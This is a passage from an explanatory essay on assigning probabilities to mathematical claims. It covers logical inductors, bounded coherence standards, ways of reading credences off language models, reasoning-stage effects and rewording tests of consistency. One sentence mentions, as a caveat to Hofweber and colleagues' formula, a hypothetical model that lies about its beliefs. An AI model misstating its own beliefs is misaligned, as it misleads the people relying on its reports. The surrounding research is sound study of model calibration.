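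Traders can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. If φ costs less than "not not φ", a trader can buy φ and sell "not not φ". Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a trader who spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once the proof process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 together, even if the axioms never settle φ or ψ separately.

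### How one trader moves a price

Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input n, although no single proof covers all inputs. Let Sₙ be the sentence "for input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". The record of the run proves each Sₙ, but the runs get longer so quickly that the proof process doesn't list Sₙ until long after day n. Suppose also that the market prices Sₙ at 60 cents on day n, for every n.

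Suppose a market keeps the price of each day's sentence at 60 cents. One trader buys a full share of the day's sentence if it costs at most 80 cents, a smaller fraction of a share as the price rises from 80 to 90 cents, and nothing above 90 cents. It then waits until the proof process lists that sentence before buying again. In this market, each round costs the trader 60 cents and returns $1, so it never has more than 60 cents at risk and is $40 ahead after 100 rounds. The market is therefore not a logical inductor.

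Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing an algorithm that sets the prices, which also shows how the mispricing ends. The algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits each to a budget, gives each a small weight, and adds up their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The map here raises the price of any sentence the traders are buying as a group and lowers the price of any they are selling.

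At first, other traders may sell Sₙ at 60 cents and balance the buyer's orders. They lose 40 cents on each share when the proof arrives, and their budgets are finite. Once their budgets run out, no one offsets the buyer's orders, and the algorithm can keep the combined orders from making a profit only by raising the price to about 90 cents, where the buyer stops buying. The buyer then holds nothing and is ready to buy every day, so the price stays up. Other traders on the list have cut-offs of 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on, and they push the price of Sₙ on day n towards $1.

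The construction also limits how long this can take. The combined orders never gain more than $1 in total, and the weighted losses of all the other traders never exceed $2. A trader with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore win at most 3 × $1,024 = $3,072, which takes 7,680 rounds at 40 cents a round. But the weights halve with each place on the list, so the limit for the trader in hundredth place is about 2 × 10³¹ rounds.

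### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. The limits are coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, its limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. If its price sank towards zero instead, a trader could spend 50 cents on one share, 25 cents on the next, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total but would own an unlimited number of shares that might each turn out to be worth $1.

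In 1964 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's credence in a general claim should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more and more instances. No computable method can meet this attractive requirement and also be coherent in the limit. For example, if the invented conjecture G is true but has no proof, its price in a logical inductor stays below $1 however many numbers pass the test.

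Logical inductors also learn patterns among theorems before the theorems are proved. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if its proof takes far longer to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones. Logical inductors learn relations between sentences in the same way. In the example above, the prices of "the program prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" for input n come to add up to about $1 by day n, although the prices don't yet indicate which is true.

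The guarantee for the digits of π depends on how hard they are to predict. Suppose a tenth of the digits in a sequence of far-off positions are 7s, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion. Nobody has proved this about π, but if it is true, the price of each sentence "this digit is a 7", on the day it comes up, tends to 10 cents. If the price stayed at 91 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and gain 81 cents on average. Logical induction therefore eventually rules out assigning 0.91 to the digit 7.

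If the market prices infinitely many sentences in a sequence near 80 cents, about 80% of them will be true in the long run, provided the share of true ones settles down. Garrabrant and colleagues show why calibration depends on this condition, using clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each cluster has its own far digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is right for anyone who can't compute the digits. But each new cluster outnumbers all the earlier ones combined, so the overall share of true sentences keeps swinging. A forecaster can therefore look badly miscalibrated on related mathematical claims even though each probability was reasonable.

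A logical inductor's price for a sentence today is also close to the price it expects on a chosen later day, so it doesn't predict that the price will move in a particular direction. Conditional on the later price being above 95 cents, its probability for the sentence today is at least about 0.95. Self-referential sentences are an exception. If φ is "the later price of φ will be below 50 cents", then φ is false whenever the later price is 50 cents or more, and the inductor's prices come to reflect this.

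### What the guarantees leave out

All these results describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because no trader can make unlimited gains from a single day. The same is true of any finite number of days. A finite record of probabilities therefore cannot show whether a reasoner meets the criterion, and researchers only have finite records of a language model.

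There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a computable formula gave, for each provable sentence and each threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above the threshold. Anyone could then test whether a sentence has a proof by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price below some threshold after the day given for that threshold. Exactly one search would succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. No algorithm can decide provability for every sentence, so no such formula exists.

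The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it searches through whole tables of prices by brute force, and it can't focus on a chosen question such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal and did not test whether a practical version with simpler traders and approximate prices would work. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent, so it gives no readable reason why a price is 70 cents rather than 60.

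### Standards for one question at a time

Two other proposals apply to a reasoner who has a particular question and limited time. *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (Gaifman 2004) requires her credences to be coherent only across the limited set of sentences she is considering, and only with respect to logical connections she is able to deduce. Her credences can change when she considers more sentences. Like Hacking's similar approach, this doesn't determine what most of her credences should be.

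*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes estimating probabilities by treating two quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related, and then correcting the estimate. Twin primes are an example. A number N near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime with probability about 1/230, and so is N + 2. If the two were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1 in 53,000. But if N is prime, it is odd, so N + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1 in 26,500. N is also not divisible by 3, so N + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4, to about 1 in 35,000.

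Each step has a stated reason, and the estimate is usable at every stage, which a logical inductor doesn't offer. The difficulty is specifying a general procedure that accepts sound corrections without being misled by a biased selection of them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that such a procedure should have and left open whether one exists.

### Is a language model like a logical inductor?

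Both systems assign probabilities to sentences and improve through the correction of errors. The parts match up roughly as follows.

| Logical inductor | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Proof process | Training text, and training problems whose answers a program checks | Much of the text is unproved and some of it is false |
| Traders | Training steps that adjust the parameters to reduce errors | A training step on text does not bet one claim against another |
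| Prices | Token probability, stated confidence or answer frequency | One claim can have several different numbers at once |
| Days | Training steps, or tokens of written working | Training stops, and the working usually serves only one answer |

Training and written working are both counterparts of a logical inductor's days. Training changes the model's parameters and so affects its answers to every later question, as a day's trading affects later prices. Written working changes only the text that the model is processing. It is the closest thing to a computation budget for a single claim, so anyone who attributes a credence to a reasoning model should specify how much working came first. But a logical inductor's guarantees cover only its own endless sequence of days, so they are no reason to expect a model's probability to be better after 10,000 tokens of working than after 1,000.

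One practical test is to compare a model's average credence in many claims before and after it does further work on them. If the early credences take proper account of what that work will show, the two averages should match. A consistent rise or fall would be a bias that the model could have corrected in advance.

The likeness is weakest for the traders. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows why with a simple model of pretraining. Half of the training text comes from an author who asserts φ and half from one who denies it. The author who asserts φ wrote 70% of the text in one recognisable style and 30% of the text in another. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives φ a probability of 0.7 when the prompt is in the first style and 0.3 when it is in the second. If the model trades at those probabilities, a bettor can sell it a share that pays $1 if φ is true for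 70 cents, buy an identical share for 30 cents, and keep 40 cents whether or not φ is true. More data doesn't help, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible and training never compares the two prompts.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the model makes no mistake in treating style as evidence about who is writing, but points out that a user's choice of wording or language is no evidence about φ. The theorem therefore shows that an ideal predictor of text can fail as a source of credences. It doesn't show how large the effect is in mathematics, where authors presumably disagree less often, or after further training that rewards correct answers.

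### Do small bets give a finite version?

Dragonevskiy replaces the endless market with a single round of bets. A bettor may trade at most one share in total, across at most k sentences connected by a known rule such as negation. Two wordings of one claim count as two sentences that should have the same price. A model meets the standard to degree (k, ε) if no such bettor can guarantee a profit above ε. Dragonevskiy calls this a degree of understanding, but it measures only whether the model's credences agree with each other.

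Suppose a model gives both a theorem and its negation a credence of 0.7. A bettor sells the model half a share of each at those prices, where a full share pays $1 if its statement is true. The bettor collects 70 cents and pays out 50 cents, since exactly one of the two statements is true, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents. If the credences are 0.7 and 0.3, the bettor collects only 50 cents and makes no profit. The bounded standard rules out the first pair of credences but permits the second, as long as no bettor within the computational limit can use a proof of the theorem. Full coherence rules out both pairs because it requires a credence of 1 in every theorem.

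The standard is also practical to check, because for a fixed k the time needed grows only as a power of the number of sentences. Checking full coherence is NP-complete even over a finite set of sentences, so no known method is fast in every case. Raising k brings in longer arguments and catches more errors, so a model that meets the standard for one k can fail it for a larger one.

However, the small-bets standard leaves out most of what a logical inductor learns. It gives a finite version of approximate coherence, but not of calibration or learning from patterns. For example, credences of 0.91 that a digit is 7 and 0.01 for each of the other nine possibilities add up to 1, so no bettor can guarantee a profit from them. Credences of 0.5 in every claim and its negation also prevent a guaranteed profit from bets on those pairs. A logical inductor would eventually abandon either set of credences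 where it is wrong, because its traders bet on long sequences of claims and profit when the credences don't match how often the claims are true.

This gap appeared in Dragonevskiy's training experiments, which used factual claims, such as capitals and the heights of mountains, but no mathematics. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training against the bettor's profits on negations and changes of question format removed most of the incoherence, but in half of the runs the credences stopped tracking the truth. Some runs gave 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme credences that were consistent but wrong. Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers largely fixed this. Over ten runs with both, the median profit from negation bets was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only on the task, and accuracy on new factual questions was about the same (85% and 83%). The Brier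 penalty alone reduced the profit from negation bets to 0.118, so training against the bets accounted for only part of the improvement.

The bounded standard also limits how far credence can fall over a long proof. Suppose a derivation starts from a claim with credence 0.99 and takes 20 steps, each using one further premise with credence 0.99. The doubt about the conclusion can be at most the sum of the doubts about the starting claim and the premises, so the conclusion must have a credence of at least 1 − 21 × 0.01 = 0.79. If a model gives it 0.60, a bettor who can trade in the whole chain can guarantee that the model loses. The inequality sets only a lower limit. A conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, so a credence of 0.95 in it may be coherent. Dragonevskiy also claims that overconfidence in a derived conclusion is exploitable, but this doesn't follow from the inequality.

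A bettor's profit also depends on how the experimenter reads the prices. Dragonevskiy took them from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. In an early run, a Cyrillic letter that labelled one option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the recorded answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run.

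## How is a credence read off a model, and which number counts?

A logical inductor assigns each sentence one number, which is its credence. A language model does not provide such numbers directly, so researchers have to decide what to ask it, which part of the output to read and how to turn the result into a number between 0 and 1. Each decision can change the number. In what follows, C is the claim from the chord problem that there are exactly 16,796 pairings.

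### Three ways to get a number

Keeling and Street sort the existing techniques into three groups. The simplest is stated confidence, in which the researcher asks the model how likely C is to be true and the model prints a number. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical routine, in which the model first answers a question and a follow-up message then asks for only the probability that the answer is correct. A script extracts the number and discards any reply it cannot read.

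Keeling and Street object that the printed number comes from a random draw, so even if the model has a credence in C, chance decides whether the text matches it. Some researchers set the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, to 0, so that the program always picks the likeliest token. The number then stops varying, but it can still be unrepresentative. Suppose a model would print 0.60 in 40% of runs, 0.80 in 30% and 0.90 in 30%. At temperature 0 it prints 0.60 every time, although the average is 0.75 and 60% of runs give at least 0.80. Keeling and Street think it more plausible to ask many times and see where the numbers cluster.

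Answer frequency also relies on repeated runs, but it counts answers instead of reading a stated probability. A researcher can ask whether C is true and count the "yes" replies, or ask how many pairings there are and count the runs in which the model answers 16,796. The results may differ because only the first question includes the number.

Token probability needs only one run. The researcher asks whether C is true and reads the probability the model computes for "yes" as its next token. An answer such as 16,796 usually takes several tokens, so the researcher has to multiply their probabilities. With three tokens at 0.80, 1.00 and 0.90, the product is 0.72. Since products shrink as answers get longer, some researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which here is about 0.90. This makes long and short answers easier to compare, but the result is no longer the probability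 of the answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that in mathematics one can use the tokens of the working instead of those of the final answer. That measures how predictable the working was, which is even further from a credence in C.

If the model replies immediately with a single token, the frequency of "yes" answers over many runs approaches the token probability of "yes". The two differ when the model writes out its working first, or when the sampling settings change the probabilities.

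### What temperature does to the odds

If xₖ is the last layer's score for token k, the token's probability at temperature T is

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T).

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

p(yes) / p(no) = exp((x_yes − x_no) / T).

Changing the temperature from 1 to T therefore raises the odds to the power 1/T. If the odds of "yes" against "no" are 3 to 1 at temperature 1, they are 3² = 9 to 1 at temperature 0.5. If the model can give only these two replies, the probability of "yes" changes as follows.

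| Temperature | Odds of "yes" to "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |

Other settings can distort the frequencies even more. In top-p sampling, the program samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. If "yes" has probability 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7, the program picks "yes" 100% of the time. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so setting k = 1 has the same effect.

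A model's credence in C, if it has one, presumably depends on the model's parameters and not on a setting the user chose. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and a top-p threshold of 1, which excludes no tokens, so that the runs follow the distribution the model learned. But they still see no positive account of why a credence should be reflected in frequencies across runs.

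There is another reason to doubt that an answer's frequency across runs measures the model's credence in it. Suppose each run is right 60% of the time and the runs make mistakes independently. The majority answer among 101 runs is then right about 98% of the time, so a frequency near 60% would justify near certainty. If the runs share a mistake, the frequency can instead be too high. For example, if every run counts nine chords instead of ten, they all print 4,862, and this wrong answer has a frequency of 100%.

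Shared mistakes are common in practice. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, sampling eight answers to each problem. In all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so agreement could still be useful overall. But the same answer frequency can justify different credences, depending on how the runs go wrong.

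### From "yes" to a credence

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are pieces of text, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a claim. Keeling and Street call a rule for getting from token probabilities to credences a "bridge principle". Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is it the case that C?" and gets the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Probability |
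|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other assent, such as "correct" or "sure" | 0.12 |
| "No" | 0.18 |
| Hedges, such as "probably" or "I doubt it" | 0.20 |

The simple bridge principle takes the credence to be the probability of "yes":

cr(C) = P("yes" | question) = 0.50.

This ignores synonyms. A model that moves some probability from "yes" to "correct" has not become less sure of C, yet its credence would fall. The additive principle therefore sums over all assenting tokens:

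cr(C) = Σ P(t | question), over every token t that means "yes", = 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62.

However, a model also gives some probability to tokens unrelated to the question, such as Keeling and Street's examples, "triangle" and "Basingstoke". The totals for assent and denial then add up to less than 1, and the credence in C falls merely because the model might write something irrelevant. Hofweber and colleagues raise a similar problem about refusals. If a model declined to answer 90% of the time, the additive principle could not give it a credence above 0.10 in any claim.

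The normalised principle deals with this by dividing by the total for assent and denial:

cr(C) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(denial)) = 0.62 / 0.80 = 0.775.

Keeling and Street reject this principle too, but Hofweber and colleagues define credence by the same ratio:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for those that dissent. Both totals include replies of several tokens, such as "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to demand a yes-or-no answer, since that would change the text the model continues. They call the result revealed belief, because the formula would give the wrong credence for a model that could lie about what it believed.

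No one can list every way to assent, so researchers approximate. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that "yes" and "no" alone may often be enough. In the example, this gives 0.50 / 0.68, or about 0.735. The result is lower than 0.775 because the approximation leaves out the other assenting replies, and the example has no other dissenting ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) goes a little further by summing over spellings of "True" and "False" with different capitals and spacing.

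With any of these ratios, the division forces the shares for "yes" and "no" to add up to 1 (here 0.775 and 0.225), so the sum is not evidence that the model is coherent. Its credence in not-C has to come from a separate question, "Is it the case that not C?", which might give 0.40 rather than 0.225. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave this possibility open. They regard agreement between dissent from C and assent to not-C as something rationality requires of a believer, not as part of what a credence is.

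Keeling and Street have another objection to all these rules. "Is it the case that C?" and "Is C true?" ask the same thing, but a model may give "yes" a different probability after each. A rule that specifies one wording therefore favours it arbitrarily. Averaging over many wordings would avoid this, but they say we would then need a reason to think the average tracks the credence.

### Can the hedges be left out?

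The normalised principle counts "yes" and "no", but not "triangle", because of what the words mean. But "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim, and Keeling and Street conclude that there is no good reason for the principle to exclude them. Including them is also hard, because if "probably" has a token probability of 0.12, that number has to be combined with the degree of confidence that the word expresses.

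Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out of their definition of credence because they treat a hedge as a comment on the model's own state. A model should write "I am certain that C" only if its credence in C is very high, and they see this match as a further norm of coherence. If hedges helped determine the credence, the definition would partly guarantee the match, so nobody could properly test whether a model's hedges fit its credences.

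This is a good reason to keep hedges out of a number that one wants to compare with hedges. It doesn't show that the remaining replies measure the credence correctly. To see what the formula assumes, count "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and the hedges as some value h in between. The average over all replies is then

0.62 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.20 × h = 0.62 + 0.20h.

This equals 0.775 only if h is also 0.775. Leaving the hedges out therefore amounts to assuming that they express, on average, the same confidence as the other replies. The formula gives 0.775 whether the hedges are all "I doubt it", in which case h might be 0.2 and the average 0.66, or all "almost certainly", in which case h might be 0.95 and the average 0.81.

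For a more extreme example, suppose a model answers "I doubt it" with probability 0.975, "yes" with probability 0.02 and "no" with probability 0.005. The formula gives 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.80, but nobody would describe a model that almost always answers "I doubt it" as 80% sure of C. The reason Hofweber and colleagues give does not answer this objection.

The damage is limited when hedges are rare. Whatever value h has, the average in the original example lies between 0.62 and 0.82, a range as wide as the total probability of the hedges. If that total were 0.01, the choice would hardly matter, so researchers should report it along with the credence. (Counting "yes" as 1 is a convention as well, since someone who is 80% sure may simply answer "yes".)

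Finding the right h for each hedge is hard. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. But they put "possible" at about 51 out of 100 on average, compared with about 37 in studies of people, and their numbers varied more for this word than for any other. Petridis and colleagues also cite Belem and others, who found that models give the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they take to be true. The value of "probably" could therefore depend on the model's confidence in C, which is what the researcher wanted to measure.

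*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) proposes using data to fit a rule that converts the probabilities of a model's replies into probabilities of the states of interest. The researcher groups the replies by meaning in advance, with a separate group for replies that fit nowhere else, and then fits the rule to the groups' probabilities. The rule must also work on new cases. In the paper's clinical illustration, replies that mean "urgent" have a total probability of 0.60, which the fitted rule converts to a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent.

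Dixon tested the method on financial text and on simulated cases with exact target probabilities. There is no such target in mathematics, because the probability axioms give C a probability of 1. One could instead fit the rule to how often claims with a similar pattern of replies are true. The resulting number would be calibrated, but that alone would not make it the model's own credence, and Dixon does not claim to have found a model's "true belief".

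### A model that is 70% sure may answer "yes" every time

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that researchers should never use token probabilities as probabilities of claims. Their example is a coin that is more likely to land heads than tails, say with a 0.6 chance of heads. A model trained only to continue text should give "heads" a probability that matches its frequency in such text, and that frequency may be biased. A model that has to predict the toss as accurately as possible should always say "heads", with a token probability of 1. Only a model that has to report the chance should produce 0.6, and it would print that number as text.

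The argument carries over to mathematics. Suppose there is a group of claims that a model cannot tell apart, 70% of which are true, and that training rewards it with one point for every correct answer. If it answers "yes" with probability q, it can expect

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q points per claim.

Setting q to 0.7, to match the share of true claims, earns 0.58, while setting it to 1 earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, although the right credence in each claim is 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the distribution learned in pretraining, so q may stop short of 1, by an amount that depends partly on the size of the penalty. Many researchers describe such high token probabilities as overconfidence. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, because nothing in the training aimed to make the token probability match the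 credence.

This is a serious problem for Hofweber and colleagues, who hold that training for truthful answers is what can give a model beliefs. Rewarding correct answers also drives the probability of "yes" away from the credence, so their formula would work worst for the models most likely to have beliefs. It might still rank claims correctly, if the model gives "yes" a higher probability for claims it has more reason to accept, but the values would not be credences.

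Tests outside mathematics also show a gap between token probabilities and the probabilities of events. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model simulated random events, such as rolling a fair die. Every reply was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities never matched the theoretical ones.

Wagner and Abend recommend that the model state the probability in its output, which they call second-order prediction. If a model is 70% sure of C, "0.70" is then the accurate reply, and training for accuracy no longer works against reporting that credence. In the abstract on the conference's website, under the title *Position*, they call this the only theoretically sound method. The May 2026 text of the paper makes a slightly weaker claim, with an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. They accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities,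 and suggest that a language model could use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model and take the probabilities from that.

The recommendation works best where training has rewarded the stated number itself, as in the experiments by Finlay and colleagues. Without such a reward, a model may print 0.70 only because people tend to write numbers like it in similar places. Even a calibrated number need not be a credence. Keeling and Street quote earlier researchers' warning that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

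The experimental evidence doesn't clearly favour stated confidence either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement between answers beat stated confidence. It adds that how researchers compare the methods can change which one looks better, even when the answers are the same. In Dixon's experiments, estimates based on the probabilities of phrases were better than the numbers the same models printed.

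### Before working, after working and after a flawed proof

The timing of the measurement matters more in mathematics than in most subjects, because a model can settle the question through its own working. A researcher can compute the ratio of assent to dissent before a reasoning model starts to work, after it has finished, or at any point in between. The invented numbers below illustrate how much the ratio for C could depend on timing.

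| Text that precedes the answer | Credence in C |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.40 |
| A sound derivation of 16,796 | 0.99 |
| A derivation of 16,796 with a gap | 0.98 |
| A derivation that counts nine chords and gets 4,862 | 0.02 |

Suppose the derivation with a gap covers only the cases of one, two and three chords, which have 1, 2 and 5 pairings, and then uses the tenth Catalan number as the answer because the Catalan numbers start the same way. The answer is right, but three cases do not justify a credence of 0.98. The Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups, also start with 1, 2 and 5, and the tenth Bell number is 115,975. The model computes a high probability for "yes" because the text just before it gives 16,796 as the number of pairings.

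Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this effect in models that read both images and text. As the working approaches a conclusion, the probability of the answer increasingly reflects how well the answer agrees with the working rather than how likely it is to be right. In one example, a model answered 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Its probability for the wrong answer rose sharply as the working approached it, and ended up higher than when the model answered without working. On tasks that included visual mathematics problems, working usually made the models more accurate but made their token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while answer frequency still separated them well.

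In Althoubi's experiments with the smaller Qwen3 model, a high answer probability was a sign of a correct answer when reasoning was off and of an error when reasoning was on, although the parameters were identical.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a simple theoretical model of how this could happen. It assumes that the language model picks a hypothesis at the start and that everything it writes afterwards tends to support it. Its confidence then grows with the length of the working, while its chance of being right stays the same. This is a strong assumption because it rules out working that uncovers a mistake and changes the answer. But Welch and colleagues found that longer working went with lower confidence on average. Confidence seems to rise because the language model commits to a conclusion, not because the working is longer.

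Stated confidence depends on timing as well. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses two prompts. One asks for the chance of solving a problem and tells the model not to solve it. The other shows the model its own answer and asks for the probability that it is correct. Finlay and colleagues write the two quantities as

P(correct | x) and P(correct | x, z, ŷ),

where x is the problem, z the working and ŷ the answer. The earlier quantity is the average of the later one over all the working and answers that the model might produce. If half of a model's runs end with a probability of 0.9 and half with 0.3, it should give 0.6 before it starts. The three numbers are all different, but none of them is wrong.

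### Which of them is the credence?

One option is to take the model's credence before it does any working. This number doesn't depend on chance differences between runs, and researchers can obtain it from every kind of model. But it leaves out most of what a reasoning model can do in mathematics. A mathematician's immediate guess at the number of pairings is not her considered opinion about C, and a few lines of calculation would replace that guess.

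Another option is to take the number at the end of a run. This is closest to how people describe each other's beliefs, since we say that someone who has accepted a flawed proof is confident of its conclusion, even if the proof supports it badly. On this view, the 0.98 after the derivation with a gap could be a real credence, though one the model should not have. However, two runs of the same model can finish at the same moment with credences of 0.99 and 0.02 in C. The credence then belongs to the model together with a particular text, so "the model is 99% sure of C" is incomplete unless it specifies the text.

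Averaging over many runs gives the model a single number again:

cr(C) = Σ P(z) × cr(C | z), over every possible working z.

Suppose 60% of runs produce the sound derivation, 25% the one with a gap and 15% the one with nine chords. The average credence is 0.594 + 0.245 + 0.003, or about 0.84. A model that could predict its own working would have given 0.84 at the start instead of 0.40. The average still depends on the sampling settings and on how much working the researcher allows. Errors that many runs share will also distort it.

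The remaining option is to attach every credence to a stage, without privileging any one number. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) does this on mathematics benchmarks, treating confidence before, during and after the model works through a problem as separate signals that are useful for different decisions. In its experiments, which used versions of a single model with 7 billion parameters, different kinds of further training were best at different stages. That would be odd if all three signals measured one underlying quantity.

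This option fits mathematics best, because a credence in a theorem depends on how much computation has gone into it. The other numbers are still useful. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular proof needs the number after that proof and some check on the proof itself. Comparing two models' opinions of C requires averages over many runs with the same amount of working.

Comparing credences between two models also requires using the same method for both. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses token probabilities for non-reasoning models and stated probabilities for reasoning models. That may be the practical choice for each kind of model, but if one gets 0.7 and the other 0.9, the difference could come from the method alone.

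## Do a model's probabilities survive rewording, negation and entailment?

Researchers can test a model's probabilities without knowing which claims are true, by checking whether the probabilities of related claims are consistent. Suppose n is the result of a long calculation that nobody has carried out, and a model gives 0.50 to "n is divisible by 6" and 0.35 to "n is divisible by 3". Every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3, so a coherent model would give the second claim at least as high a probability as the first.

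A bettor can profit from this mistake without calculating n. She sells the model a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if n is divisible by 6, and buys from it a 35-cent ticket that pays $1 if n is divisible by 3.

| n | She pays out | She collects | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 6 | $1 | $1 | $0.15 |
| Divisible by 3 but not by 6 | $0 | $1 | $1.15 |
| Not divisible by 3 | $0 | $0 | $0.15 |

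She gains at least 15 cents whatever n is. If the model had given 0.425 to both claims, its total squared error would also have been at least 0.011 lower in every row. But the test doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are too high or too low. Both are too low if n is 12 and too high if n is 7.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that if a model passes, meaning that no combination of bets guarantees a profit, de Finetti's result implies that its answers are coherent. No further test of the same answers can then find them incoherent. The answers may still be badly wrong, since a model that gives probability 1 to both claims passes even if n turns out to be 7.

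### The same theorem in other words

Equivalent sentences must have the same credence, so rewording a theorem is the simplest test. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) took 103 theorems from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, so each original statement had a machine-checked proof. GPT-4o then reworded each theorem in up to eight ways. It swapped in synonyms, rephrased quantifiers such as "every", switched between active and passive voice, changed the notation, reworded connectives such as "if and only if", reversed comparisons, unpacked definitions, or changed the mathematical register. Nine models answered TRUE or FALSE to each of the resulting 760 items, which included the originals.

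Thomas and Thomas considered only theorems that a model had answered correctly in the original wording, and counted how many had at least one rewording that flipped the answer. They did not count the theorems that a model got right in every wording, because that would mostly measure its accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time, independently for each wording, would get seven wordings in a row right only 70% of the time. To compare models on the same theorems, they used those that all nine models had got right.

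Their main comparison used a smaller set of 50 theorems and 366 items, which included 43 such theorems. DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on two of them (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on eighteen (41.9%). The full set included 84, and the same two models had the lowest and highest rates, 9.5% and 41.7%. The other models were mostly too close together to rank. A theorem counts towards these rates if any rewording changed the model's answer, so the chance that a single rewording changes it is much lower.

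The models also differed in which kinds of items they failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the items with a reversed comparison, while GPT-4o failed none. On items with unpacked definitions, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6%. In one case, Sonnet accepted that the square root of x is at least 0 for every real x, but rejected the claim that 0 is at most the square root of x. Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so both sentences are true there. Someone who follows ordinary usage might reject both, because negative numbers have no real square root, but accepting only one is inconsistent under either convention.

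### How far can one trust the flips?

Thomas and Thomas audited 15 items with reworded connectives and found that seven rewordings wrongly turned a one-way implication into an equivalence. In one, the new statement was that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part. That is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1, so a model that answered FALSE was correct. To catch such errors, they flagged any rewording that at least six of the nine models rejected after accepting the original, and they left flagged items out of the flip rates. This filter also removes correct rewordings that mislead most models, and it keeps faulty ones that only a few models reject.

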